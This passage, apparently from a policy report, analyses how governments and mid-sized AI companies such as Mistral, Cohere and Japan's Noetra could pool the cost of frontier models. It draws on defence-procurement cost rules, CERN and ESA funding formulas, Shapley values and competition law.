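| $100 million | $20 million | About one adaptation of an open-weight model a year | About 700 |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | More than four times Z.ai's yearly R&D compute | About 36,000 |
| $100 billion | $20 billion | Roughly Anthropic's R&D compute at its late-2026 rate | About 710,000 |

A sensible goal for a government with $100 million is better public services in languages that foreign models handle badly. It could adapt an open-weight model two or three times and spend the rest on datasets and tests. This would give it almost no bargaining power, but better services don't require any. Training a model from scratch would probably be a waste, unless the government wants the research for its own sake and says so.

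With $5 billion, a competent team could follow some months behind the frontier. This is also the sum a government could most easily waste without noticing, because the model would work. On the earlier assumptions, storing open-weight models and buying the chips to run them would cost about $1 billion over the five years and provide most of the protection against a cut-off. The other $4 billion would then have to achieve more when spent on a national model than on computing for researchers or nearly 29,000 vouchers. It might if the armed forces or intelligence services have important work for which they reject every downloadable model. The government should then pay in stages and stop if the national model doesn't beat the downloadable ones at that work. Without such a need, it should spend the $4 billion on something else.

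A budget of $100 billion would pay for about five years of R&D compute at one leading company's current rate, with nothing left for staff. If the company's budget doubled every year and the government's stayed flat, the government's would be a sixteenth as large by the fifth year. The programme would cost far more than a country needs to spend to follow behind the frontier, but too little to stay at it, so a single country would almost certainly waste much of the money. It could instead build about 2.5 gigawatts of data centres, which would be useful whichever models it ran on them. A frontier model would make sense only if other governments added several times as much.

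## How sharing the cost works, and what it adds

Several governments could share the cost of a frontier model that none of them could afford alone. AI models suit cost sharing unusually well because the development cost is fixed and the weights are non-rival, meaning that one country's use of them doesn't leave less for the others. Ten governments could all run copies of the same model, and the nine extra copies would cost almost nothing to make. A fighter jet, by contrast, can't patrol over Spain and Poland at the same time, so each air force has to buy its own.

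They would still have to pay for inference. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies of it. If n partners split the development cost F equally, then

Cost per partner = F ÷ n + its own inference

Suppose F is $4 billion a year, about what Anthropic spent on R&D compute in 2025, and each country spends another $2 billion a year running the model. A country would then pay $6 billion a year alone, $3 billion in a group of four, and about $2.4 billion in a group of nine. Adding partners would reduce its share of F, but it would still pay the full $2 billion to run the model.

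The partners could also share a data centre for inference, but heavy use in one country would then slow the service in the others, because they would all be using the same chips. A government that runs its copy on its own chips avoids this and can keep the model running if the partners fall out.

### The square-root rule

The simple formula assumes that a group can build a model as cheaply as a single developer. Governments that develop weapons together have seldom managed this, because they have to agree on what to build, who manages it and whose companies do the work. A rule of thumb in defence procurement holds that the total cost rises with the square root of the number of partners:

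Total cost = F × √n, so each partner pays F ÷ √n

| Partners | Total cost ($ billion) | Each pays ($ billion) | Each would pay without the penalty ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 5.66 | 2.83 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 12.00 | 1.33 | 0.44 |

Every partner still saves money, but the group gets less for what it spends. If nine governments paid $1 billion each, their $9 billion would buy what one efficient developer could get for $3 billion. The leading developers' research budgets at least double every year, so losing two-thirds of the money would set the group back by a year or more.

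The penalty also weakens the case for a shared fallback model. In the earlier example, ten countries each paid $100 million a year for a $1 billion programme, and each broke even if the chance of a cut-off was 5% a year. Under the square-root rule, each would pay $316 million a year and break even if the chance was about 16%.

### How good is the evidence for the rule?

Andrew Moravcsik, in *The European armaments industry at the crossroads*, traces the rule to a French official's rough estimate from the 1970s and finds no empirical basis for it. Lorell and Lowell (1995) agree in *Pros and Cons of International Weapons Procurement Collaboration*, a study for the research organisation RAND, though they note that the US Defense Department's inspector general used the rule in 1992 to estimate savings.

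Both studies discuss a version of the rule that concerns the cost of each finished weapon. In *A Primer to Collaborative Defence Procurement in Europe*, Heuninckx (2008) applies the rule to total development cost, which is closer to the case of an AI model, and considers it a reasonably good estimate. He worked at the time for OCCAR, which manages joint European arms programmes. His source for the rule is a 1980 study by Mark Lorell, who later co-wrote the sceptical RAND report.

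The best support comes from Britain's National Audit Office, in *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001). It found five joint projects for which officials had also estimated the cost of a comparable national project. The table gives the estimated cost of joint development as a percentage of the national cost.

| Project | Partners | Officials' estimate | Square-root rule |
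|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin helicopter | 2 | 143% | 141% |
| TRACER armoured vehicle | 2 | 141% | 141% |
| Tornado aircraft | 3 | 161% | 173% |
| Common New Generation Frigate | 3 | 179% | 173% |
| Eurofighter aircraft | 4 | 196% | 200% |

The estimates match the rule very closely, perhaps suspiciously so. They date from when governments approved the projects and are not final costs, and nobody can check what the rejected national projects would have cost. If some officials used the rule to make their estimates, the match is not evidence that the rule is correct.

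Other evidence on the savings is mixed. Moravcsik found that joint European fighters gave slightly more performance for their cost, on average, than fighters that one European country developed alone. Heuninckx reports that each partner usually pays 70% to 75% of what a national programme would cost, whereas the rule predicts 71% for two partners but only 50% for four. Some opponents of joint projects put the saving at 5%, because armed forces have to maintain old equipment until the new equipment arrives.

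Joint projects may also be more likely to run far over budget. Lorell and Lowell compare cost overruns on French military aircraft between 1965 and 1970. National programmes ranged from 3% under budget to 33% over. Three joint programmes went over by 17% to 37%, and a fourth, the Jaguar, developed with Britain, by 309%. The Atlantic Council's *A Better Business Model for Transnational Armaments Cooperation* cites a 1999 McKinsey review, which found that cost overruns were 30% higher on transnational projects than on comparable national ones. Heuninckx, however, finds little difference between joint and national projects.

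Partners probably pay some penalty, but its size is uncertain. The British comparisons stop at four partners, so the $12 billion figure for nine is an extrapolation. A finance ministry could replace √n with n^a and try several values of a. When a is 0 there is no penalty, at 0.5 the formula is the square-root rule, and at 1 sharing saves nothing. If a is 0.25, nine partners would spend $6.9 billion in total, or about $770 million each.

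### Would an AI project pay the same penalty?

A shared AI model would avoid some of the problems that raise the cost of joint weapons projects. Partners in those projects often insist on having their own production lines, and consultants to the National Audit Office estimated that joint programmes achieve only about half the economies of scale of national ones. An AI developer has no production line to duplicate. Partners also disagree about what a weapon should do, but governments could share one base model and adapt it to their own languages and laws, for perhaps $19 million each on the earlier estimate.

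A chip-hour also costs no more when four governments share the bill, so the penalty should fall mainly on staff and management. In the breakdown by Cottier and colleagues, staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs. If staff made up 40% of a $4 billion budget, and four partners needed twice as many people but the same computing, the total would be $5.6 billion, rather than the $8 billion it would be if every cost doubled. Each partner would pay $1.4 billion.

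The partners could lose this advantage by insisting that the developer split each training run among their national data centres. Chips at one site would sometimes sit idle until data arrived from another. If that halved their utilisation, the computing for the run would cost twice as much.

Delay is a bigger danger for AI than for weapons. Britain was buying equipment through 36 joint programmes, which had slipped by 28 months on average, and managers blamed co-operation for 11 of those months. An aircraft that will fly for decades is still useful if it arrives 11 months late. But the best open-weight AI model trails the leaders by only about three months, so a joint developer that would otherwise have matched the leaders but lost 11 months to negotiations would release a model worse than the best open-weight one.

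Adding partners may not make the delay worse. *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations* (Hartley and Braddon, 2014) found no evidence that development takes longer with more countries, although poor data made this hard to test. Heuninckx thinks much of the delay comes before development starts, while governments agree on requirements, funding and the division of work. The Eurofighter partners took a year to agree how the aircraft should perform and three more to decide which parts needed new designs. Decades later, the National Audit Office (2011) still described the project's management arrangements as "complex and inefficient".

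Governments sharing an AI project would therefore need to agree on a multi-year budget and then leave technical decisions to the developer. If they wanted a say in every model, they would probably pay closer to the full penalty.

### Sharing by national income

Equal shares are simple, but Estonia could hardly pay as much as Germany. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, sets contributions by national income. Its 2018 scale used each member's average net national income over 2013 to 2015, converted into Swiss francs. Averaging over three years keeps the shares fairly stable.

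For 2026, CERN lists total contributions of CHF 1.23 billion from its 25 members. The table also shows what some of them would pay towards a $4 billion AI programme if they split the cost in the same proportions.

| Member | Share | Contribution to CERN (CHF million) | Share of $4 billion ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 20.4% | 252 | 818 |
| United Kingdom | 15.1% | 186 | 603 |
| France | 13.0% | 160 | 519 |
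| Switzerland | 3.8% | 47 | 151 |
| Estonia | 0.2% | 2 | 7 |

With this kind of formula, governments don't have to argue every year about who pays what, and even the poorest members can afford to join. But the formula doesn't account for how much each country would use the model, and the project depends heavily on a few large members. If Germany left, the others would have to pay about 26% more to keep the same budget.

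CERN also tracks each member's share of supply contracts, which national income doesn't determine. According to its *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses*, the laboratory divides that share by the member's share of the budget and calls a country "poorly balanced" if the result is below 1.

### Fair return

At the European Space Agency (ESA), this ratio has much more influence on who gets contracts. ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution* sets out the principle of fair return:

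Return coefficient = country's share of contracts ÷ country's share of contributions

A country that pays 10% of the budget and receives 8% of the contracts has a coefficient of 0.8. ESA aims for an overall coefficient of 1 and sets minimum returns for each category of programme. It weights contracts by their technological interest so that no country gets only routine work. Companies bidding for a contract have to consider the rule when they choose partners.

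Fair return helps ministers justify the cost at home. The industry association Eurospace argues, in *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return*, that the rule has come to guarantee public funding for the European space sector. Eurospace's members receive the contracts, so they have an interest in making that argument, but Moravcsik also finds that nearly all successful joint European arms projects used the rule.

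The drawback is that the best company for a job may be in a country that isn't due the work. Lorell and Lowell describe how German companies insisted on developing the Tornado's complicated swing-wing section because they had less experience than British ones and wanted to learn. Heuninckx cites estimates that fair return can add 33% to 100% to a programme's cost. On a $4 billion programme, that would be about $1.3 billion to $4 billion.

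ESA is now trying a looser version of geo-return. De Selding reports in *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules* that lead contractors will be able to pick the best team regardless of nationality, and may have to change subcontractors later. European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”* reports that ESA's director general still calls the principle "very fundamental". OCCAR balances work against contributions over many years and across all its programmes, so individual projects don't have to balance.

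Fair return would work badly for an AI developer. Hardware makes up about half to two-thirds of development costs, and most of that money would go to Nvidia and its suppliers whatever the members agreed. The members could share out only the rest, and much of that would pay researchers, who work best in one or two teams. It would make more sense for a member to get its return as data centres or as places for its engineers on training programmes.

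### Shares in a company

Governments could instead own the developer together, with votes and profits in proportion to what each has paid. Joint arms projects already link influence to payment informally. Britain planned to buy 316 TRACER vehicles and the United States at least 1,000, but Britain paid half of the early costs so that it would have an equal say. On the Joint Strike Fighter, Britain paid around 10% of the cost of an early phase and had only limited influence.

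Ownership makes it easier for members to come and go, because a member that wants to leave can sell its shares if it finds a buyer. But an AI developer keeps needing more money, and a member that doesn't contribute more will own a smaller share. Suppose a government pays $1 billion of the first $4 billion and owns 25%. If the other members put in another $8 billion the next year at the same share price, and the government adds nothing, its stake falls to about 8%. Shareholders may also want profits, while the ministries that use the model want low prices.

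### The Shapley value

None of these rules accounts for how good a model each partner needs. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a method in 1953 that can do so. It calculates how much each partner would add to the cost if the partners joined one at a time. That amount depends on the order in which they join, so each partner pays its average over every possible order, called the Shapley value.

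Suppose countries A, B and C want models that cost $2 billion, $4 billion and $10 billion. The most expensive model can do everything the cheaper ones can, so the group needs to build only that one.

| Order of joining | A pays ($ billion) | B pays ($ billion) | C pays ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 0 | 10 |
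| C, B, A | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 0.67 | 1.67 | 7.67 |

Splitting the cost in stages gives the same answer more quickly. All three countries need at least a $2 billion model, so they split the first $2 billion equally. B and C split the next $2 billion, and C pays the last $6 billion alone. If they split the full $10 billion equally, each would pay $3.33 billion, and A would leave because it could build its own model for $2 billion. Under the Shapley value, all three pay less than they would alone.

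That assumes working together adds no cost. Separately, the three models would cost $16 billion. The square-root rule puts the joint model at √3 × $10 billion, or $17.3 billion, so the countries would spend less by building their own. The rule may exaggerate the added cost when one partner pays for most of the project and can make most of the decisions. But it suggests that sharing works best among countries that want similar models. If all three wanted the $10 billion model, they would save $12.7 billion by sharing, even with the added cost.

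The method also gives countries a reason to understate what they need. If B claims the $2 billion model would be enough but still receives the same weights as everyone else, its bill drops to $0.67 billion and C's rises to $8.67 billion. Arms projects that divide costs by planned orders have a similar weakness, because a government can reduce its share by ordering less. When Germany cut its Tornado order by 98 aircraft, Britain's share of the work rose from 42.5% to 47.7%.

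### Free-riding and members-only models

A country could pay nothing if it expects to get the model anyway. If nine governments split the cost of a $4 billion model under the square-root rule, and each values the model at $1.5 billion more than the best free alternative, each pays $1.33 billion and gains about $170 million.

If the developer releases the weights openly, a government that leaves the project still gets the full $1.5 billion of value without paying. After one departure, the remaining eight governments would each pay $1.41 billion, slightly less than the model is worth to them. If a second government left, the other seven would each have to pay $1.51 billion, which is more than that value, and the project would collapse. Without the penalty for working together, the project could continue after six departures, since the three remaining members would still pay only $1.33 billion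 each.

Outsiders who use the model without paying do no direct harm unless they compete with the members. Their use costs the members nothing, and they may find flaws or publish improvements. Free-riding becomes a problem when too few governments are left to pay for the model.

Countries that fund a model together could give its weights only to members. James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) explains how to provide goods that a group can share among its members and keep from outsiders, such as a swimming pool. Each new member lowers everyone's fee but makes the pool more crowded. The club should stop growing when the extra crowding would harm existing members more than the lower fee would help them.

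A new member can use the model without limiting the others' use of it, but can also slow the group's decisions. Suppose each new member delays the model by a month, and each month of delay costs every member $100 million. Under the square-root rule, the seventh member saves each of the others about $121 million, so the club should admit it. An eighth would save them only $98 million each, so the club should stop at seven. If Hartley and Braddon are right that extra partners don't slow development, the club could grow much larger.

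Keeping the weights within the club would be hard, because nine governments would each hold a copy and a single leak would make the model available to everyone. The developer could instead keep the only copy and offer members an API, but they would then depend on the country that hosts it, and they joined to avoid that kind of dependence.

Withholding the next model from a member that stops paying is a more practical penalty, although the member keeps the weights it already has. The penalty matters much less to a country that wants only a fallback than to one that wants its companies to compete with the best. A club that shares a fallback would therefore need long-term commitments from its members at the start.

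Early access is a compromise in which members get the model first and everyone else gets the weights some months later. Whether it prevents free-riding depends on how quickly the model loses value. If the model in the example kept half its value after six months, a government that waited would get $750 million of value for nothing, while one that joined would have a net gain of only $170 million. If working together carried no penalty, each of the nine members would pay $440 million and have a net gain of about $1.06 billion, so joining would be better than waiting.

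### When rivals should do research together

Companies have another reason for caution, because their partners may also be their competitors. Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin studied this problem in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). In their model, two companies sell the same product. Each decides how much to spend on research that lowers its production costs, and then how much to produce. Some of the research leaks, so for every dollar that one company's research cuts from its own unit cost, the other's unit cost falls by β dollars, where β is between 0 and 1.

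One company's research makes it a tougher competitor, but also gives its rival some free knowledge. The net effect on the rival's output is proportional to 2β − 1. When β is above 0.5, the rival gains. Companies that decide separately ignore this gain and do too little research, so deciding jointly leads to more research, more output and lower prices. When β is below 0.5, the rival loses, and companies that decide together will agree to do less research. These results assume that the companies still compete for customers after the research is done.

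The model leaves out the main attraction of a shared AI programme, which is the saving from not doing the same experiments twice. Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang added full sharing of results in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (1992). In their model, when companies competed on quantity, those that shared everything and set their research budgets together produced the greatest benefit. Companies that shared everything but set their budgets separately did less research than if they had not shared at all, since each could rely on the other's work. Partners in an AI project should therefore agree on how much each will contribute as well as on sharing what they learn.

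Spillovers in AI, where one developer benefits from another's research, seem to be large, since followers stay within months of the leaders. That strengthens the case for joint research among middle-sized providers. But in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, the two partners make up the whole industry. If OpenAI and Alibaba can learn from the partners' discoveries as easily as the partners can, the partners will still do less research than would be best for everyone.

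### One joint model is one bet

Pooling the money also means trying fewer approaches. Suppose four countries run separate programmes, each with a 20% chance of producing a good model. If the programmes succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%. If the four would share a successful model, a joint programme is better only if its chance of success is higher than 59%, or if it costs much less. In practice, separate teams would use similar chips and published methods, so they would often fail for the same reasons, and the chance that at least one succeeds would be lower than 59%.

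The comparison changes when success depends on size. If each national programme had only a 2% chance of reaching the frontier, at least one of four would have about an 8% chance of getting there. A joint programme with a 20% chance would be more than twice as likely to succeed. The argument for diversity is therefore strongest for modest models, which several countries can afford to develop separately, and weakest for frontier models.

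Relying on one model is also a security risk. Lorell and Lowell mention the argument that allies shouldn't use identical weapons, because an enemy who finds a way to defeat one can defeat them all. Similarly, an attacker who learned to manipulate a shared model could do so in every member's ministries. Members could reduce this risk by keeping a different open-weight model in reserve.

Moravcsik suggests that governments trade freely in weapons systems that cost less than $500 million to develop, back competing international groups for those between $500 million and $2 billion, and build a single joint system above that, because duplicating the research would cost too much. These thresholds are for late-1980s weapons, so they don't transfer directly to AI, but a similar division could work within one programme. Partners could pay several small teams to test different methods, then put most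 of the money behind whichever did best. The teams would have to share their results, and governments would have to accept that another country's team might win.

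## Pooling among companies outside the United States and China

Mistral and Cohere each fund their own research programme. Together they sought about $8.4 billion from investors in September and October 2026, less than Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter.

| Company | Revenue | New money | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Over $400 million a year in February 2026, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026 | €3 billion ($3.4 billion) | About $4.6 billion planned for European data centres |
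| Cohere | $240 million in 2025 | Up to C$7 billion ($5 billion) | About $1.2 billion planned in Canada by 2030 |
| Anthropic | About $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Published a share prospectus in November 2026 | Nearly $10 billion spent in the third quarter of 2026 |

The information on Mistral's revenue and building plans comes from a Chinese financial news report, 中财网's *Mistral AI估值飙至231亿美元 收入暴增20倍* (2026). Samsung Electronics led Mistral's latest funding round, which valued the company at more than €21 billion, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Cohere is worth about the same. *‘Frontier fatalism’* (Dina, 2026) reports a valuation of C$35.7 billion including new investment, of which the Canadian government will provide up to $1.14 billion.

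*Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal* (Deutscher, 2026) is the source for Cohere's 2025 revenue. Cohere says its recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current contracts, grew by more than 165% in the year to September 2026. It gives no total, but growth at about that rate from at most $240 million would bring recurring revenue to roughly $640 million or less. Anthropic earned that much in three or four days. Mistral's planned spending on building would pay for about 120 megawatts of data centre capacity at Epoch AI's typical cost, and Cohere's would pay for about 30.

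Much of this money pays for work that both companies do. Each has to filter web text, test different mixtures of training data, write software to keep thousands of chips busy and set problems for reinforcement learning. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimates in *How open model ecosystems compound* (2026) that research and development accounts for about 80% of the computing that goes into a leading model.

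Suppose two providers each spend $500 million a year on R&D compute, of which $400 million goes on experiments. If half of each provider's experiments duplicate the other's, running them once would save $200 million, or a fifth of the combined budget. Training one base model instead of two would save up to $100 million more. Nobody has published a measurement of how much the experiments overlap, so the saving could be much smaller.

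Companies can share this work in several ways.

| Arrangement | What they share | Who owns the weights | Where rivalry returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | Everything | The merged company | Against other developers |
| Jointly owned developer | A research team and its models | Usually the joint company | In the products its owners build, and over whose needs come first |
| Shared base model | The cost of one model | A sponsor or consortium, which may publish them | In post-training and the services sold on top |
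| Shared computing or data | Chips or training material | Each company owns its own | In everything else, and over who gets the chips first |

### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Cohere and the German company Aleph Alpha announced in April 2026 that they would combine, and signed a definitive agreement on 16 September. The combined company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, with more than 1,000 staff. Riehl (2026) reports in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* that the companies call the deal a merger but that Cohere is in effect the buyer. As of September, regulators had yet to approve the deal, and the companies expected to complete it by the end of the year.

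A merger reduces duplicated research most thoroughly, because one management decides what to train and one company owns the result. But Cohere's merger with Aleph Alpha removes little duplication. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* reports that Aleph Alpha had already stopped competing to build large language models and was concentrating on small models and helping customers use AI.

Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) reported for Reuters that Cohere's shareholders are due to receive about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%. At the reported valuation of $20 billion, the 10% stake would be worth about $2 billion. Savings on research can hardly explain that price, since Aleph Alpha had raised only $126 million in venture funding and its 2023 revenue was below €1 million, according to 中财网's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026).

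Cohere was probably paying for customers and a presence in Germany. Aleph Alpha has long worked with German public bodies, and one of its main shareholders is Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl. Schwarz is putting $600 million into Cohere, and its cloud business will supply computing power. Schwarz is also building a German data centre with room for 100,000 AI chips.

A merger between Cohere and Mistral would remove far more duplicated work, but their government shareholders might oppose it if the main laboratory of the company they invested in had to move across the Atlantic. Cohere made commitments to Canada in return for the country's investment, and Prime Minister Mark Carney said the company planned to keep its headquarters there. Mistral's investors include the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the state of Luxembourg.

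### Noetra, a developer with 44 investors

Japanese companies have set up a jointly owned developer called Noetra, which began full-scale research in July 2026. Its core members are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) reports 44 investors in total. The participants include steelmakers, banks and the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, as well as AI developers such as Preferred Networks and Sakana AI.

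Noetra wants to build models for robots and other machines. Its chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, who worked on language models at SoftBank, calls the company a "last chance" for Japan (Stan, 2026, *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*).

The Japanese government will provide up to ¥1 trillion ($6.2 billion) over five years. Chen (2026) reports in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* that ¥387.3 billion of this is for fiscal 2026 and that later payments depend on progress. The full sum averages about $1.2 billion a year, which is more than five times what Z.ai was spending on R&D compute when it prepared to list its shares, but about a sixteenth of Anthropic's rate in late 2026.

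| Date | What Noetra plans |
|---|---|
| From fiscal 2026 (ending March 2027) | A reasoning model with strong Japanese, developed in phases |
| April 2027 | Construction starts on a computing centre with about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips |
| June 2028 | The chips start operating |
| By fiscal 2028 (ending March 2029) | A model that processes text, images, video and audio |
| Fiscal 2030 (ending March 2031) | AI that understands physical space and works in real surroundings |

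This is a slow timetable for a language model. Noetra will use computing from other providers in Japan until its own chips start operating, 23 months after the July launch. By then, the leaders' research budgets will be almost four times as large if they keep doubling each year, and the price of a given level of performance will have dropped more than a hundredfold if it keeps falling 13-fold a year. Google's Gemini could already process text, images, video and audio in 2024, so Noetra's 2028 model will need to do more than that to attract users.

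The robot model has a better chance of staying useful. Language models learn mostly from text that any developer can collect, but little of the data that factory machines record is on the public web. Noetra's members own many such machines and could supply that data. A robot that packs boxes reliably would also still be useful after someone releases a better model. But foreign companies are working on robot models too, and they have several years before fiscal 2030 to collect their own data.

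By paying in stages, the government limits its losses, since it still holds about 61% of the money after the first year. A first version of the reasoning model might be ready to test before construction of the data centre starts in April 2027. If that version is worse in Japanese than the best open-weight model, the ministry could tell Noetra to adapt an existing model and use its computing for robots. That would be harder once the data centre is half built.

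Noetra's engineers come on secondment from the core members, Preferred Networks, a national research institute and other participants, so the company gets an experienced team without having to outbid American employers. But the engineers' careers still depend on their original employers, which may prefer to keep their best people. Engineers who return will spread what they have learned through Japanese industry, but Noetra will have to keep replacing them.

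NEC's announcement says that Noetra will make its models available externally in stages, but not who will own the weights or whether members will get them first. Without an advantage of this kind, a company could wait for the release instead of investing. The terms also matter because the members will still compete for customers. NEC says it will build its own specialised models on top of Noetra's, and Fujitsu and Hitachi sell AI services to many of the same kinds of customer.

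The owners' interests already differ in other ways. SoftBank has promised to provide Noetra with AI infrastructure. If SoftBank charges for it, it will gain from a large computing bill that the other owners and taxpayers help pay. Fanuc and Yaskawa both need better robots, but neither has an obvious reason to give the other its best factory data.

### A base model that rivals build on

Companies can share a base model without jointly owning a developer. Each would add its own data and post-training, then compete for customers. *Against Comparative Advantage* proposes this arrangement for national laboratories, whose models would lower research costs for domestic companies.

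Nvidia is paying for something similar, the Nemotron coalition, which it announced in March 2026 and named after its family of open models. A company that builds on Nemotron saves most of the cost of a base model, as Singapore did with SEA-LION. Nvidia gains because every company that adapts or runs the model needs chips. In *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary*, Nvidia looks forward to a time when "every country will build it and every company will use it".

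That gives Nvidia a good reason to support open models, but not to help companies merge their research and buy fewer chips. It has also invested in both Mistral and Cohere, so it benefits when both expand.

Nvidia could also lose interest, and Lambert considers how in an earlier article, Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*. Nemotron might compete too successfully with the models of Nvidia's biggest customers. The largest AI companies might design their own chips, leaving Nvidia with less profit to spend on free models. Or Nvidia might do so well that it keeps its best model for itself. *Against Comparative Advantage* also expects a limit to Nvidia's support. If Nvidia stopped releasing models, companies could keep using the weights they had downloaded, but they would have no right to the next version.

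Lambert therefore expects companies that rely on open models to form a consortium to fund them. Each might pay a tenth of the cost of a near-frontier model, or a fiftieth if enough companies joined. In return, they could influence decisions such as the model's size, or get the model early enough to prepare their own tools.

If the programme cost $2 billion a year, 50 members would pay $40 million each. Under the square-root rule for joint weapons projects, they would pay $283 million each. The true figure should be much nearer $40 million if members subscribe and leave the work to one team, but they may want more control for their money.

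Lambert's own first instinct is that a consortium will fail, because training a good model requires a team to concentrate on one set of needs, and a consortium would try to serve everyone. He thinks rising costs will eventually force companies to form one anyway, but so far they haven't. He predicted that Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai would show signs of financial trouble in the coming years, but Moonshot and Z.ai have kept releasing strong models, and Z.ai's share price soared in the first half of 2026. Few companies will pay even a fiftieth of the cost of training a model while they can download a good one for free.

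A British project has signed up large companies as future users. Cosine, a start-up about three years old, plans to train a model called Lumen Sovereign on the public supercomputer Isambard-AI. Constantin (2026), in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*, reports that 11 firms, including BT, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and BAE Systems, have signed memoranda of understanding to help shape the model.

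Their advice could help Cosine build something that banks and defence companies will use, but a memorandum of understanding doesn't normally oblige anyone to pay. The companies would be pooling their demand more than their development work, because Cosine would do the training. The three banks would still compete against each other with whatever they built on the model. A firm order from even one of them would be better evidence of demand than all 11 memoranda.

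### Sharing chips and data

Developers can also share computing while each trains its own model. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 10,000 chips for a year costs about $175 million. Two companies that each needed them for six months could take turns and split the cost. But a developer has plenty of experiments to run between final training runs, and both companies would want the chips most urgently just before a release.

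Ordering computing together may save more. Anthropic's accounts show how much extra a company can pay when it buys computing at short notice. Two middle-sized providers could sign a longer and larger contract than either could risk alone, though they would have to agree in advance who pays if one runs out of money. Cohere and Aleph Alpha plan to pool their computing, according to Constellation Research's *Cohere acquires Aleph Alpha to form US AI counterweight* (2026), but a merged company, unlike two separate ones, doesn't have to negotiate over who uses it.

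Companies can easily share public data, such as filtered web text or recordings of a minority language. Sharing the data that distinguish one provider from another is much harder. Mistral, for example, promises customers that they can use its products without exposing their valuable data to anyone outside their own organizations, so it could hardly pool those data with Cohere.

### What competition law allows

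Competition law generally allows rivals to do research together. EU law bans agreements that restrict competition, but a 2023 regulation automatically exempts joint research that meets certain conditions. All partners must have full access to the final results. If they are competitors, their combined share of the relevant market must not exceed 25% when they sign. The exemption lasts for the length of the project, and for seven years after the first sale if the partners also exploit the results together.

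The partners generally can't use the project to fix prices or limit output. They also can't forbid each other from doing independent research in unrelated fields, or in the same field once the project ends. A shared base model with competing products built on it fits these rules fairly well. Partners above the 25% limit aren't automatically breaking the law, but they have to show that the benefits of their agreement outweigh the harm.

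Whether Mistral and Cohere would qualify depends on how regulators define the market. By the estimate cited earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have 88% of the market for business API access, which leaves 12% for all other companies combined, well below the 25% limit. But Riehl describes Mistral and Cohere as the only leading AI laboratories outside the United States and China. If regulators counted only customers who insist on a leading supplier from outside those two countries, Mistral and Cohere's combined share could be far above the limit.

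Japan's competition authority usually sees no problem with joint research if the participants' combined market share is 20% or less. Noetra's members have a small share of the market for AI models, but some are among the world's largest makers of industrial robots, so its robot research might need closer review. In the United States, courts weigh the benefits of joint research against any harm to competition. Partners who notify the authorities in time avoid the triple damages that companies normally risk in private lawsuits.

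Seconded engineers can share what they know about training models, but the joint company has to take particular care to stop them from passing on their employers' prices or product plans. This adds some legal work but doesn't explain why pooling is so rare.

### Why companies prefer to work alone

Companies seem to have a strong motive to keep their methods secret, though the evidence is indirect. Lambert observes that AI companies often build private versions of open-source tools and promote their better performance to customers. He also points out that nobody has published a complete recipe for large-scale reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models. Mistral gives away the weights of some models, but another company can't work out from the weights alone how to repeat the training.

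Rival Chinese developers share more than this. Lambert writes that their detailed technical reports save other companies from testing the same ideas, so those companies get part of the benefit of pooling without a contract. But a report appears only after the experiments are finished, so it can't stop two companies from running the same ones at the same time. Leading American companies can read the reports too, but they gain less because they are usually some months ahead.

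Investors may be a bigger obstacle. Cohere's value roughly tripled in a year, and Mistral raised €3 billion on the promise of expanding its own frontier research. Both valuations rest partly on the belief that the company has its own technology, and that belief would be harder to maintain if a rival had helped develop the technology. A company that can raise billions alone also has little need for a partner. But investors can also encourage pooling, as Schwarz did when it backed Aleph Alpha's merger with Cohere.

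Mistral and Cohere both sell mainly to large companies and governments that want control of their data, so differences between their customers are a poor reason for them to work apart, though such differences are a good reason for a bank and a robot maker to want different models. The buyers also don't keep to one supplier. HSBC is a Mistral customer and has signed up to help design Lumen Sovereign, while Fujitsu is a Cohere customer and participates in Noetra.

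## Pooling among governments

Governments can raise far more money than Mistral or Cohere, and they have no investors to reassure about trade secrets. Several researchers have therefore proposed an AI developer that countries would fund together, either without the United States or under its leadership.

### The main proposals

In a November 2025 blueprint from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of middle powers with a few core research sites. Members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff, and appointed managers would run the project without asking governments to approve each decision. The founders would choose whether to license the model weights to members, keep them on central machines or publish them.

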